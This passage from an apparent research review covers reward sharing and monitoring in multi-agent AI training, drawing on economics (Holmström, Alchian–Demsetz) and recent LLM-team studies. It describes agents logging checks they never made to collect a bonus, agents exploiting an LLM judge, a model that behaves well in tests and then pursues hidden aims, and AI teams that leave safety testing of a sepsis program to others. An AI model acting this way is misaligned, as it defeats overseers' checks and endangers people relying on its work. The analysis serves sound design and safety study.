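Both distortions arise because the Shapley value averages the benefit of an agent's effort over teams that are missing some members. If the effort is worth more alongside the full team, the average is too low and the agent free rides. If it is worth less, the average is too high and the agent works too much. The average is right when contributions simply add up.

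Ben-Gal and Tong prove that the trainer can avoid the problem by averaging over what missing agents currently tend to do, instead of treating them as idle by default. Suppose two essential agents always work, and agent 1 stops once. With idleness as the default, both agents' Shapley values fall from 5 to 0. With current behaviour as the default, agent 1's value falls by 10 and agent 2's stays the same. Agent 1 bears the whole loss from stopping, so it has the full incentive to work.

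In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose Shapley values as training rewards for teams of language models, though they have not run any experiments. A planner, a database agent and an analyst would split the score of a successful run, and an agent that lowered the score would receive a negative share. Yang and colleagues expect an agent that duplicates a teammate's work to earn almost nothing. But by the calculation above, if either of two agents could do the job alone and both do it, each earns half.

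### COMA and learned counterfactuals

Difference rewards depend on what the shared reward would have been if an agent had acted differently, and many environments cannot be rewound to find out. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar et al., 2017) introduced COMA, a method that uses a neural network to estimate this. COMA became a standard reference point for later work.

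1. During training, a central network called the critic learns Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect when the team takes joint action a in situation s.
2. For each agent, the program holds the teammates' actions fixed and calculates the average Q-value over the agent's own possible actions, weighted by how often its policy chooses them.
3. The agent's advantage is the Q-value of what the team actually did minus this average:

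   Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(b) × Q(s, b, a₋ᵢ), summed over agent i's possible actions b.

4. After training, the agents act on their own observations and no longer need the critic.

This is the average-action version of the difference reward, but it uses estimated future rewards instead of the immediate reward. It doesn't need extra simulations or a hand-picked default action. The critic takes the teammates' actions as input and returns one value for each action of a single agent. For five agents with ten actions each, it needs 10 outputs instead of 100,000.

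Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in small StarCraft battles in which every agent received the same reward for damage, kills and victories. The table shows the average percentage of battles won. The method in the third column is the closest comparison to COMA because it also has a central critic, but it subtracts one ordinary baseline for the whole team.

| Team | Separate critics (better of two versions) | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA | Hand-written rule |
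|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56% | 83% | 87% | 35% |
| 5 marines | 63% | 71% | 81% | 66% |
| 5 wraiths | 57% | 76% | 82% | 70% |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27% | 39% | 47% | 63% |

COMA's baseline added between 4 and 10 percentage points. But in the mixed team, COMA did worse than a simple rule that told the units to advance and attack one enemy at a time. Moving from separate critics to a central one usually mattered more than the choice of baseline.

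#### Effects that arrive later

A critic is hard to train because its targets depend on its own estimates of later rewards, which keep changing. In *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) avoid this by learning only the immediate reward. They calculate a difference reward at every step and add these up over the episode.

They also offer a proof that this leaves the average update unchanged, but the proof works only for tasks with a single step. Suppose a scout can open a gate in step 1, and in step 2 the team earns 1 if the gate is open, whatever anyone does then. The scout's difference reward is zero in step 1, because the team earns nothing yet, and zero in step 2, because the scout's action in that step makes no difference. The scout therefore receives nothing for opening the gate, although the team's reward depends on it. The proof assumes that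 the subtracted terms don't depend on the scout's first action, but the term subtracted in step 2 depends on whether the scout opened the gate.

COMA does not have this flaw, because its Q-values include later rewards. A trainer with a simulator can also avoid it by replacing the agent's action and running the task to its end.

Castellini and colleagues point out that if the subtracted term does not depend on the agent's own action, a poor estimate of it adds noise but does not change the average direction of training.

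### When only one answer counts

Ben-Gal and Tong study teams of language models in which a program called a router selects one answer, and the reward depends only on that answer. They prove that rewarding only the agent that wrote the selected answer changes what the agents learn.

Suppose the router selects agent 1's answer 80% of the time and agent 2's 20% of the time. A correct answer is worth 1. The table shows average amounts.

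| Correct answers | Shared reward | Agent 1's pay if only the selected agent is paid | Agent 1's contribution | Reward that agent 1 takes from agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Only agent 1's | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only agent 2's | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

Agent 1's contribution is the team's reward minus the reward the team would have received if agent 2 had answered alone. In each row, agent 1's own reward equals its contribution plus the reward it takes from agent 2 by being selected instead. An agent trained this way learns to get its answer selected, even when a teammate's answer is just as good. When its wrong answer displaces a right one, it receives 0 instead of the −0.8 that would reflect the harm.

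Rewarding only the selected agent divides the reward according to what the agents write, so they have an incentive to compete for it. In eight small systems for which Ben-Gal and Tong could calculate the updates exactly, this method ended up performing worse than the shared reward every time.

The shared reward gives the right average update. Subtracting a baseline that the agent's own answer doesn't affect leaves that average unchanged, by the cancellation argument above. As Ben-Gal and Tong conclude, such signals can help only by lowering noise.

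Their nine-agent experiment shows how much lower noise helps. The router chose at random, so even the selected-agent method was unbiased there. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, at different learning rates (the size of each training step).

| Learning rate | Shared reward | Selected agent only | Contribution signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +4.6 |
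| 0.00001 | +2.8 | +6.5 | +4.9 |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 | +2.4 | +8.3 |
| 0.00004 | −45.2 | −10.9 | −7.5 |
| 0.00008 | −58.4 | −56.0 | −49.7 |

The contribution signal worked best at twice the best learning rate for the shared reward. When each was trained at its own best rate, the contribution signal scored 5.5 points higher than the shared reward, but the 95% interval is wide, from 0.1 to 20 points. It beat the selected-agent method in 21 of 30 comparisons, which is not enough to rule out chance.

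A badly estimated contribution can be noisier than the shared reward. As the router learned to choose between three agents, it came to select some of the answers only rarely. One way of estimating contributions divides by the probability of selection, and this made its updates 15 times as noisy as the shared reward's. A version without this division had 27% less noise than the shared reward, but it became almost twice as noisy when Ben-Gal and Tong added GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation. Since GRPO is common, their results may not apply directly to much current training.

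### Removing one role at a time

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, trained pairs of language models in which a Thinker writes out reasoning and a Solver gives the final answer. Their method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer without the Thinker's text. The Thinker's credit is the pair's score minus the Solver's solo score. The Thinker gets 0 if the Solver would have been right anyway, and negative credit if its text misled the Solver. There is no final answer without the Solver, so the Solver learns from a mixture of the pair's score and its solo score.

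The table shows accuracy on the 500 problems of MATH500 after training with GRPO.

| Model | Untrained pair | Shared reward | CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 54.0% | 60.0% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.2% | 51.8% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 74.4% | 75.4% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 46.4% | 78.0% | 79.4% |

CCPO led with all four models, but only by 5 to 11 problems, and each score comes from a single training run. Across all the mathematics benchmarks, it did better in 13 of 18 comparisons. Some differences were large, in both directions. On AMC23, a set of 40 problems, CCPO raised the smallest model's score from 20% to 35% but lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's from 57.5% to 45%. With a different training algorithm, GSPO, one model scored 84.4% on MATH500 under CCPO and 87.0% under the shared reward.

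Li and colleagues argue that CCPO discourages free riding because a redundant Thinker no longer gets credit for the Solver's success. However, their own theorem shows that the subtraction does not change the Thinker's average update. The Thinker also has no private cost, so it has no economic reason to free ride.

Their argument about noise is also weaker than it looks. They compare CCPO with a shared reward that has no baseline, but GRPO already subtracts the average score for the same problem. Suppose the pair solves a problem 75% of the time and the Solver alone solves it 50% of the time. The variance of the pair's score is 0.19. If the program subtracts the score of a separate solo answer in each attempt, the variance rises to 0.44, because luck affects the solo and joint answers independently. The gains may therefore come from something else, such as the Solver's practice at answering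 alone.

To check whether the Thinkers were contributing, Li and colleagues removed them after training. Accuracy on MATH500 fell by 1.4 to 4.6 percentage points in the three models they tested, so the Thinkers were of some use. But without the same test on pairs trained with the shared reward, we can't tell whether CCPO made them more useful.

### The price of counterfactuals

Without a learned estimate, each agent's difference reward requires another run of the task. A team of 100 sub-agents would need 101 runs for every training attempt. Crediting individual messages takes even more computation. If three agents each send 20 messages, there are 60 messages to replace. Only one of the 84 works in Zhang's survey estimates counterfactual credit for single messages. Malenfant's CREDIT multiplies the computation again by replaying each game with several hidden hazards. Exact Shapley values require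 a result for every possible subset of the team, or 1,024 subsets for ten agents. The amount of computation is one reason to train without individual credit.

Difference rewards can also mislead anyone who reads them as a measure of each agent's worth. If two reviewers both catch the same error, each has a difference reward of zero. A developer who removed every agent with a score of zero would remove both, and the error would get through. When two mistakes cause a failure only in combination, correcting either one would have prevented it, so the same calculation assigns the entire loss to each. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which traces failures of language-model agents to particular steps, uses Shapley values in such cases to divide the blame equally. It is safer to remove agents one at a time, recalculating the others' contributions after each removal.

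## Monitoring individual agents

Rerunning a task without each agent in turn takes a lot of compute, so a trainer may prefer to watch what the agents do. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972) that firms exist largely because teams need monitoring. When two men lift cargo into a truck together, no one can tell from the loaded weight how hard each man lifted. Both may gain by hiring a monitor who observes them, sets their pay and can replace them.

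The monitor could slack too. Alchian and Demsetz proposed letting the monitor keep whatever is left after paying the others. If careful monitoring raises a crew's output from 100 to 120 and wages come to 90, the monitor's income rises from 10 to 30. A company that trains AI agents is already in this position, because it pays for the computing and keeps what the agents produce. But if it delegates the monitoring to an AI supervisor, it has to give the supervisor an incentive to do it well.

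### Which signals are worth having

Holmström, in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), worked out when it helps to observe something besides output. A signal y is valuable if and only if it carries information about effort that the output x does not. Formally, y is worthless if the joint probability of x and y, given effort e, splits into two factors:

f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) × h(y | x).

Once x is known, the second factor is the same whether or not the agent worked, so y adds no information about the agent's effort. This result is called the informativeness principle.

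Suppose a company hires a person to test its software. A release works 80% of the time if the tester makes an effort and 40% of the time otherwise. The tester dislikes risk and values pay of s at √s. Making an effort lowers that value by 1, and another job would be worth 2 on the same scale. If the company could see the effort, it would pay 9 for it, since √9 − 1 = 2. If it can see only whether the release works, the cheapest contract that makes effort worthwhile pays 12.25 when the release works and 1 when it fails. That averages 10, so hidden effort costs the company an extra 1 per release.

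Now suppose the company also keeps an activity record. The record looks good 60% of the time if the tester works and 40% of the time otherwise, whatever happens to the release. The best pay follows a rule that Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, compares to statistical inference. In this example the rule is

√pay = 3 + 0.75 × (1 − P(evidence if slacking) / P(evidence if working)).

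| Release | Record | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Good | 12.25 |
| Works | Poor | 10.16 |
| Fails | Good | 5.06 |
| Fails | Poor | 0.14 |

Average pay falls to 9.75, so the record saves the company 0.25 per release even though it is a poor guide to effort. The saving arises because the company can motivate the tester while exposing them to less risk. If keeping the record cost more than 0.25 per release, the company would do better without it. A count of customer complaints that depended only on whether the release worked would save nothing, however accurate it was.

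Similarly, Holmström notes that if a homeowner's precautions affect the chance of a burglary but not the amount stolen, the insurance policy should have a fixed deductible. The size of the loss gives no further evidence about the precautions.

A signal can also be useful because it reveals bad luck. In Holmström's 1979 paper, a repairman's effort affects how long a machine is likely to run, but the machine can stop because of a part he doesn't control. If the owner can find out which part failed, the repairman should earn more when it was the part outside his control. For an AI agent, a record that a website was down would serve the same purpose.

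#### Comparing agents with one another

Other agents' performance can also reveal luck. If every agent does badly on the same day, the task was probably hard. Holmström's 1982 paper on teams showed that comparing agents is useful only for the information it provides, and that making them compete has no value in itself. GRPO uses this kind of comparison when it measures each attempt against others at the same problem, because their scores show how hard the problem is.

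In his lecture, Holmström warned that comparing people who work together can harm their cooperation or lead them to collude. GRPO largely avoids these problems because it compares separate attempts, usually by the whole team. Ranking teammates within one attempt would give each a reason to make the others look worse.

#### Checking only sometimes

Holmström points out that an employer can save money by investigating only after bad results, or at random, instead of monitoring constantly. If the check is accurate and the employer can impose a heavy enough penalty, even a tiny chance of a check will deter shirking.

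Rare, large penalties work less well for an agent that learns by trial and error. Suppose an agent saves 0.2 by skipping a step. A penalty of 0.2 on every skip would exactly cancel the saving, and a penalty of 20 on 1% of skips would cancel it on average. But the rare penalty has a standard deviation of about 2, ten times the saving. In most batches of attempts, the agent would skip the step and lose nothing, and training would reinforce skipping until a penalty was applied.

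### What a trainer can and cannot see

Employers often can't see what their workers do, but a trainer can usually log an AI agent's every message, tool call and movement, so the agent's actions are seldom hidden in Holmström's sense. However, the trainer often can't tell from the log whether an action mattered or was what it appeared to be. For example, the trainer may see that a reviewing agent opened a file and wrote "no errors found", but not whether anything in the file affected the verdict.

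Holmström's employer wants such signals because risk-averse workers demand extra pay for uncertain wages. An agent trained to maximise its average reward is not risk-averse, and rewarding it for output alone would require no extra reward in the software example. Monitoring AI agents is useful instead because it can identify who slacked when agents have private costs and divide the reward, and can make the learning signal less noisy when they don't.

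Rauba and colleagues argue in a January 2026 position paper that multi-agent systems should be treated as principal-agent problems. They are less optimistic about observation. They say that a supervising model would have to read every sub-agent's documents, tool calls and reasoning. If twenty sub-agents each processed 100,000 tokens, the supervisor would have 2 million tokens to read, and language models tend to lose track of information in long texts. Written reasoning may also misrepresent how a model reached its answer, and future models may reason in internal calculations that nobody can read.

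Rauba and colleagues expect the objection that better technology will solve this problem. They reply that if monitoring took no effort, there would be little reason to delegate. This argument is good for a deployed supervisor, which has to act while the work is going on, but weaker for a trainer, who can study the logs afterwards, give each log to a separate reader and examine only a sample.

Hidden action occurs when an agent does something unseen after receiving a task, such as secretly skipping a check. Hidden information occurs when an agent conceals what kind of agent it is before it receives the task. For example, it may behave well in tests so that its developer will deploy it, and then pursue other aims. Watching the work may expose the skipped check, but the developer needs better tests before deployment to find an agent that is hiding its aims.

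In one worked example, a mine owner can't see whether a miner works hard. The miner finds either $2,000 or $500 worth of gold, and hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one third to two thirds. A $100 bonus for the larger find makes hard work worthwhile for the miner without any monitoring, and it raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. The bonus works because there is only one miner, so nobody else's effort affects the result.

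The principal-agent framework doesn't fit idle agents that receive the whole reward and bear no private cost, because their interests don't conflict with the trainer's.

### Ray's model of team size and supervision

Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, asks how many agents a designer should employ, how strongly to reward them and whether to pay a supervisor. Each of n identical agents makes an effort eᵢ at a cost of c × eᵢ²/2. The designer sees only a noisy measure of their total effort,

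y = e₁ + … + eₙ + noise,

where the noise has a variance of G(n) × σ². G grows faster than the team, on the assumption that large teams are disproportionately hard to assess. Each agent receives a fixed payment plus a bonus of b for every unit of y, so it chooses an effort of b/c. The agents dislike risk to a degree r, and the designer has to compensate them for it.

If a unit of effort is worth q to the designer, the best bonus for a given team is

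b = q / (1 + r × c × G(n) × σ²).

A full bonus of q would produce the first-best effort, but it would make the agents' rewards too noisy. The measure is noisier in a larger team, so the bonus has to be smaller.

The designer can also change the team's size. Suppose G(n) = n², and q, c and r all equal 1. The table shows what happens when σ doubles from 0.1 to 0.2.

| Situation | Agents | Bonus b | Profit |
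|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 10 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| σ = 0.2, same team | 10 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| σ = 0.2, best team | 5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

With a fixed team, the designer has to weaken the bonus. With a smaller team, the measure becomes accurate enough to restore the old bonus, and profit is higher. This holds whenever G(n) is a constant times n to some power γ greater than 1. At the best team size, r × c × G(n) × σ² always equals 1/(γ − 1), so the best bonus is always

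b = q × (γ − 1)/γ.

Noise, risk aversion and the cost of effort affect the number of agents but not the bonus. For other forms of G, these factors also change the bonus, though less than they would with a fixed team. Ray expects the exact result to fail when agents differ in their costs.

If ten agents each receive 0.5 per unit of team output, their bonuses total five times the output's value. The designer recovers the money through negative fixed payments. Holmström's impossibility result does not apply here because it requires payments that add up to the output. Only risk keeps effort below the first best.

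#### What a supervisor adds

In the second half of the model, a supervisor can spend an amount m on monitoring, which divides the variance of the noise by m and costs the supervisor k × m. The designer can't observe m, so it pays the supervisor a bonus of β per unit of y as well. Monitoring makes the supervisor's pay less variable without raising its average, so a risk-averse supervisor will spend something on it. The workers benefit too, since their bonuses depend on the same measure.

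In the example with σ = 0.1, a supervisor with k = 0.25 raises the best team size from 10 to 25 and profit from 2.5 to about 3.1, while the workers' bonus stays at 0.5. Ray shows that hiring a supervisor increases profit only if it allows a larger team, and in this example the team has to more than double.

In the model, the designer should spend less on supervision when performance becomes harder to measure. If the variance σ² doubles, the most profitable team with a supervisor shrinks from 25 agents to about 12, the supervisor's bonus falls from 1.77 to 1.25, and the supervisor does half as much monitoring. Profit is then about 1.6, slightly less than the 1.8 the designer could earn with seven agents and no supervisor.

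These results depend on the agents being averse to risk. If r is zero, the best bonus is q for a team of any size, and the supervisor has no reason to monitor any agent. Ray suggests that an AI agent may be averse to risk because a run of low payoffs could exhaust its budget and shut it down, and treats risk aversion as a stand-in for a preference for safety. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so a trainer would have to build the aversion in. Ray ran no experiments with agents, and the paper's simulations plot its formulas. Ray also assumes an honest supervisor that reduces noise, but a real one might misjudge the work or be misled by it.

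### Finding idle agents by their effects

*Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2023) describes an early attempt to detect idle agents during training. The method gives each agent the full team reward if the agent's observations helped to cause it and zero otherwise, so an idle agent gets nothing for its teammates' success.

They take their definition of a cause from the economist Clive Granger. One series of events "Granger-causes" another if its past values improve predictions of the other. Because this tests only prediction, an agent can pass without contributing to the reward. For example, if an agent always wandered towards the prey just before its teammates caught the prey, its movements would help to predict the reward even though it had no part in the catch.

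The first version of the method used hand-written rules. In one game, four agents on a 14 × 14 grid hunt two prey, and it takes at least two agents working together to catch one. Each capture normally gives every agent 5 points. Under the new rule, an agent gets credit only if a prey was in its view just before the capture. In another game, agents cut down trees that each require between one and four agents at once. To get credit there, an agent must also have enough agents in view, counting itself, to cut down at least one of the trees.

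Pina and colleagues report that these rules improved the teams' results and the agents' individual skills. They then trained a network to find the causal links from recorded games, which would remove the need to write a rule for each task.

Unlike a difference reward, the rules change the agents' incentives. Suppose two agents are about to catch one prey. A third agent can earn 5 points by coming close enough to see that prey, although its help isn't needed and the other prey is still free. An agent that drove the prey towards its teammates from a distance and then lost sight of it would earn nothing. Pina and colleagues prove that the factor does not stop learning from converging, but learning can converge without reaching the best policy for the team.

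Newer methods for language models score the process message by message. Examples include Zhang and colleagues' attention test for influence and Malenfant's CREDIT, which replays a game without a query. Both measure a step's effect rather than how good it looks. Having a separate model judge every turn is riskier because agents may learn to exploit the judge, as Zhang and colleagues suspected theirs had.

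### Paying for visible effort

A trainer who can't measure the effect of an action may reward the action itself, for example by adding reward for every check that appears in the log. Holmström mentions a human case in which strong sales bonuses at the American bank Wells Fargo led some managers to sell phony accounts.

Suppose four agents divide a reward equally. A careful check would raise the reward by 0.4 and subtract 0.3 from the return of the agent that makes it. The team would gain a net 0.1, but the agent would receive only 0.1 of the extra reward and lose 0.2 overall. The trainer therefore adds a bonus of 0.6 for each check in the log. An agent can also log a check it has not made, which subtracts 0.05 from its return.

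| Action | Agent's payoff without the bonus | Agent's payoff with the bonus | Change in the team surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Real check | −0.2 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| False entry | −0.05 | 0.55 | −0.05 |

The bonus leads the agent to write a false entry, which makes the team worse off than if nobody had checked. A larger bonus would not help, because it would raise the payoffs from the real check and the false entry equally. Once an agent has learned to write the log entry whether or not it does the check, the entry is no longer evidence of effort.

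The trainer needs a way to distinguish real checks from false entries, and could plant known errors in some of the files. If 5% of files contain an error that only a real check would find, a penalty of more than 3 for missing one makes a false entry less attractive than a check, because the expected penalty then exceeds the 0.15 advantage of lying (0.05 × 3 = 0.15). The planted errors have to look like ordinary ones, or the agent may learn to recognise them and check only those files.

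Reports can also be padded without containing false entries. If longer reports receive more reward, training makes reports longer. A grader like Park's, which favoured visible discussion, would encourage this padding.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

The best recent evidence on checking comes from language models that their developer had already trained individually. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks. The teams achieved more for the business but followed ethical and safety aims less closely. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why, using five of Anthropic's Claude models.

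In one task, the agents wrote a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them, the minimum needed to reach 95%, would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, so the agents could not meet both targets.

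In some runs, a single agent wrote the whole program for detecting sepsis, and in others, a managing agent divided it into eight parts and assigned each to a coding agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps were 12 to 17. A model's gap on one task was therefore a poor guide to its gap on the other.

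To find out what the teams did differently, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. Teams were less likely than single agents to do each of these things. Some agents saw a problem and left it to others, or argued that it didn't need fixing.

They then tried several changes to the teams. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the ordinary team's safety score, averaged across all five models. The third column gives the share of the sepsis improvement that disappears after allowing for differences in testing, noticing and fixing.

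| Arrangement | Sepsis | Share linked to checking | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 74% | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% | 1.5 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 6% | 5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 | 62% | 8.5 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coding agents, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. The specification was a document the manager wrote and shared before dividing up the work. Teams came reliably close to the single agent only when they had both, and even then Opus 4.6 teams closed only part of the gap on the news task. The specification hardly changed how often agents tested the program, but Srinivasan and colleagues think it made them more cautious in their own parts.

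The group chat's effect varied widely between models. On the sepsis task it raised the score by 54 points for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.7, but lowered it by 3 for Opus 4.6. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help either, whether the reviewers were separate agents, fellow coders or the manager, and even when their instructions emphasised the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety also did not close the gap on the sepsis task.

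Assigning monitoring to one agent worked better than assigning it to all of them, much as Alchian and Demsetz would have recommended. But the safety lead needed only the assignment and the authority to act on what it found, and received no share of the proceeds or any other reward for monitoring.

The link between checking and higher scores is less certain than the benefit of the lead. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the team structures at random but not the checking, so something else about the careful runs might have raised their scores. The model that read the transcripts also had each run's outcome, although it had to support every finding with a quotation. On the news task, differences in checking accounted for only 16% of the gap between teams and single agents, and this share was not statistically significant.

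The safety score rises when a program treats more patients, whatever the cost, so a team could score badly because it gave more weight to the budget rather than because it did less work.

These teams had not trained together on a shared reward, and running a test carried no penalty for the individual agent, so their failure to check is not free riding in the economists' sense. Each coder was following instructions that covered one part of the program. Srinivasan and colleagues note that keeping to an assigned task is often sensible, because agents that exceed their instructions can also cause harm. If a team were trained on the sepsis score, its agents might learn to test the whole program without a named lead, or they might learn that another agent usually does it.

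## Principals who break the budget

Holmström's remedy for free riding doesn't require anyone to monitor the agents. An outsider, or principal, promises each agent a bonus if the team's output reaches the first-best level. If output falls short, the agents get nothing and the outsider keeps what they produced. Economists call this outsider a budget breaker because the agents' payments no longer have to add up to the output.

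### A bonus for reaching the target

Border gives two conditions for the scheme. Each agent's bonus must exceed its cost of effort at the first best, and the bonuses must add up to less than the first-best output. In the additive example, the first-best output is 2 and each agent's effort costs 0.5, so a bonus of 0.9 per agent meets both conditions. The table shows what happens if agent 2 makes the first-best effort of 1.

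| Agent 1's effort | Output | Agent 1's bonus | Agent 1's payoff | Outsider keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 0 | −0.405 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.295 | 0.3 |

Each agent does best with an effort of 1. Holmström's theorem doesn't apply to the scheme because a shortfall of 0.1 cuts the agents' total pay by 1.8 instead of 0.1.

The scheme also has an equilibrium in which neither agent works. If agent 2 does nothing, agent 1 would need an effort of 2 to reach the target. That would cost 2 and earn 0.9, so agent 1 does nothing either. A bonus above 2 would make it worthwhile to work alone, but then one agent could do all the work while the other collected the same bonus without working, and the surplus would still be zero.

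Even at a bonus of 0.9, the agents may share the work unequally. Efforts of 1.3 and 0.7 also reach the target, and the harder-working agent still gains slightly because its effort costs 0.845, less than the bonus. Neither agent would change its effort alone, although the surplus is 0.91 instead of the 1 produced by equal efforts. A bonus barely above 0.5 would rule out such unequal splits, since neither agent would then accept much more than half of the work.

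### An outsider who profits from failure

The last column of the table shows a weakness. The outsider keeps 0.2 if the team succeeds and almost 2 if it just misses the target. Suppose the outsider secretly offers agent 1 a payment of 1 to stop slightly short. Agent 1 gets 1 instead of 0.9, and the outsider keeps nearly 1 instead of 0.2. Agent 2 has worked for nothing, and if it expects such a deal, it won't work in the first place.

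Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, argued that this kind of temptation can make the arrangement not credible. They suggested that this is why firms rely much more on active monitoring than on budget breakers, even though a budget breaker would save the cost of supervision.

It is also useful that the outsider gains when the agents fail, because someone has to stop them from cancelling the agreement when they narrowly miss their target. Rasmusen notes that a manager who is owed the money will do this. The manager works for the agents, who hire an outsider to enforce the penalty they set for themselves.

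### When luck affects the output

The example assumes that effort determines output exactly. Suppose instead that luck changes output by a random amount between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. If both agents make an effort of 1, the team's output now reaches 2 only half the time. Each agent then expects a bonus of 0.45 for an effort that costs 0.5, so both do nothing.

A larger bonus can make efforts of 1 an equilibrium again, though doing nothing is also an equilibrium. Each extra unit of effort raises the chance of success by one half, so a bonus of 2 makes that unit worth 1 to the agent, which equals its marginal cost at the first best. But the outsider has to pay 4 whenever the team succeeds, while output is then only between 2 and 3, so an outsider with little money could not promise this bonus. The outsider breaks even on average only because it keeps all the output when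 the team fails.

### Punishing everyone but one

In 1987, Rasmusen showed that a team whose members dislike risk may not need an outsider. The agents agree that if output falls short, a lottery will decide who pays. Under a "scapegoat" contract, the lottery picks one agent to pay a fine, and the others share the output and the fine. Under a "massacre" contract, everyone pays except the agent the lottery picks, who takes everything.

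Suppose three agents together normally produce 3 and receive 1 each, and none can pay a fine of more than 2. If output falls just short of 3, the payments are approximately as follows.

| Contract | Unlucky agents | Lucky agents | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scapegoat | One pays 2 | Two receive 2.5 each | 1 |
| Massacre | Two pay 2 each | One receives 7 | 1 |

Under both contracts, the payments add up to the output. An agent that slacks slightly trades a certain payment of 1 for a gamble worth about 1 on average, which a sufficiently risk-averse agent won't accept. Rasmusen proves that such a contract can sustain the first best if the agents dislike risk enough or can pay large enough fines. The massacre contract is the riskiest possible gamble, so if any contract that divides the output works, the massacre contract does too.

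Here nobody outside the team gains from a shortfall. The agents must still hold the lottery before they can agree to cancel it. Until they know who has lost, they would all prefer an ordinary split, but afterwards the winners will refuse to cancel. Rasmusen regards the absence of luck as a major weakness of the model, because if output sometimes fell short by accident, the massacre contract would punish more innocent agents than the scapegoat contract would.

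These contracts would not help ordinary learning agents. An agent trained to maximise its average reward treats the massacre as an equal split with extra noise, because its average payment is always the output divided by the number of agents. In the two-agent additive example, it would learn to make an effort of 1/2, as it would under the equal split.

### Bonuses as training rewards

A trainer can give agents Holmström's bonuses without spending anything, and nobody has a reason to bribe an agent to shirk, because no outsider profits when the team fails. But giving every agent a copy of the team's reward already breaks the budget, since the agents' rewards no longer sum to the team's, and this is usually better than using bonuses.

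One reason is that the bonus gives a learner almost no information until the team is close to the target. Suppose each agent's effort averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 from random exploration. Their combined effort then reaches the target of 2 in about one attempt in 5,000. In all other attempts, working harder only increases an agent's effort cost, so training pushes both agents towards doing nothing. If each agent's reward is instead the output itself, an extra 0.1 of effort always adds 0.1 to that reward, and effort rises from the start.

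GRPO can make this worse. If every attempt in a group misses the target, the rewards differ only in the agent's private costs. Dividing by the standard deviation then turns these small differences into a full-strength signal to work less.

The bonus gives the agents a strong learning signal when they are close to the target. When both agents average an effort of 1, an agent that adds 0.1 raises the chance of success from 50% to 69%. The agent gains 0.17 and loses 0.105 to the extra effort, so the agents learn to work slightly more than the first best as a safety margin. A trainer could therefore start with a low target and raise it as the team improves.

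The bonus also requires the trainer to know the first-best output in advance. Some tasks have a natural target, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem, but a trainer who wants the best possible research report doesn't know what score that report would get. Copying the score to every agent requires no such target.

### Where budgets still bind

Budgets return when the thing that agents receive is scarce, or when the training formula makes their credit add up to a fixed total.

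#### Shared allowances

*Global Coherence* (2026) tested how teams of agents based on GPT-6 Sol handle a limit of 20 calls to one tool, shared across the team. Ordinary teams made between 57 and 72 calls. Showing them the running total lowered the median from 70 calls to 29, but four of the five teams still went over the limit. Appointing a budget owner who refuses calls beyond the limit worked, as did giving each role its own quota.

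The owner has to count the resource that the teams overuse. In an earlier set of 27 runs, a guard made no difference because it tracked an internal ledger, while the teams exceeded their limit of 20 shell commands by issuing 22 to 67.

These agents did too much rather than too little, and the test doesn't show that private incentives were the cause. The drop from 70 to 29 suggests that they partly lacked information about one another's calls. Holmström's theorem concerns limits on what agents earn, not on what they use. *RCR-Router* (2025) limits use by assigning each agent a maximum of 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens of context. The program that sets these limits is penalized for the whole team's tokens and delays, but the agents earn nothing for tokens they leave unused. If they did, each would have a reason to read less even when reading more would help its teammates.

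#### A fixed pot of rewards

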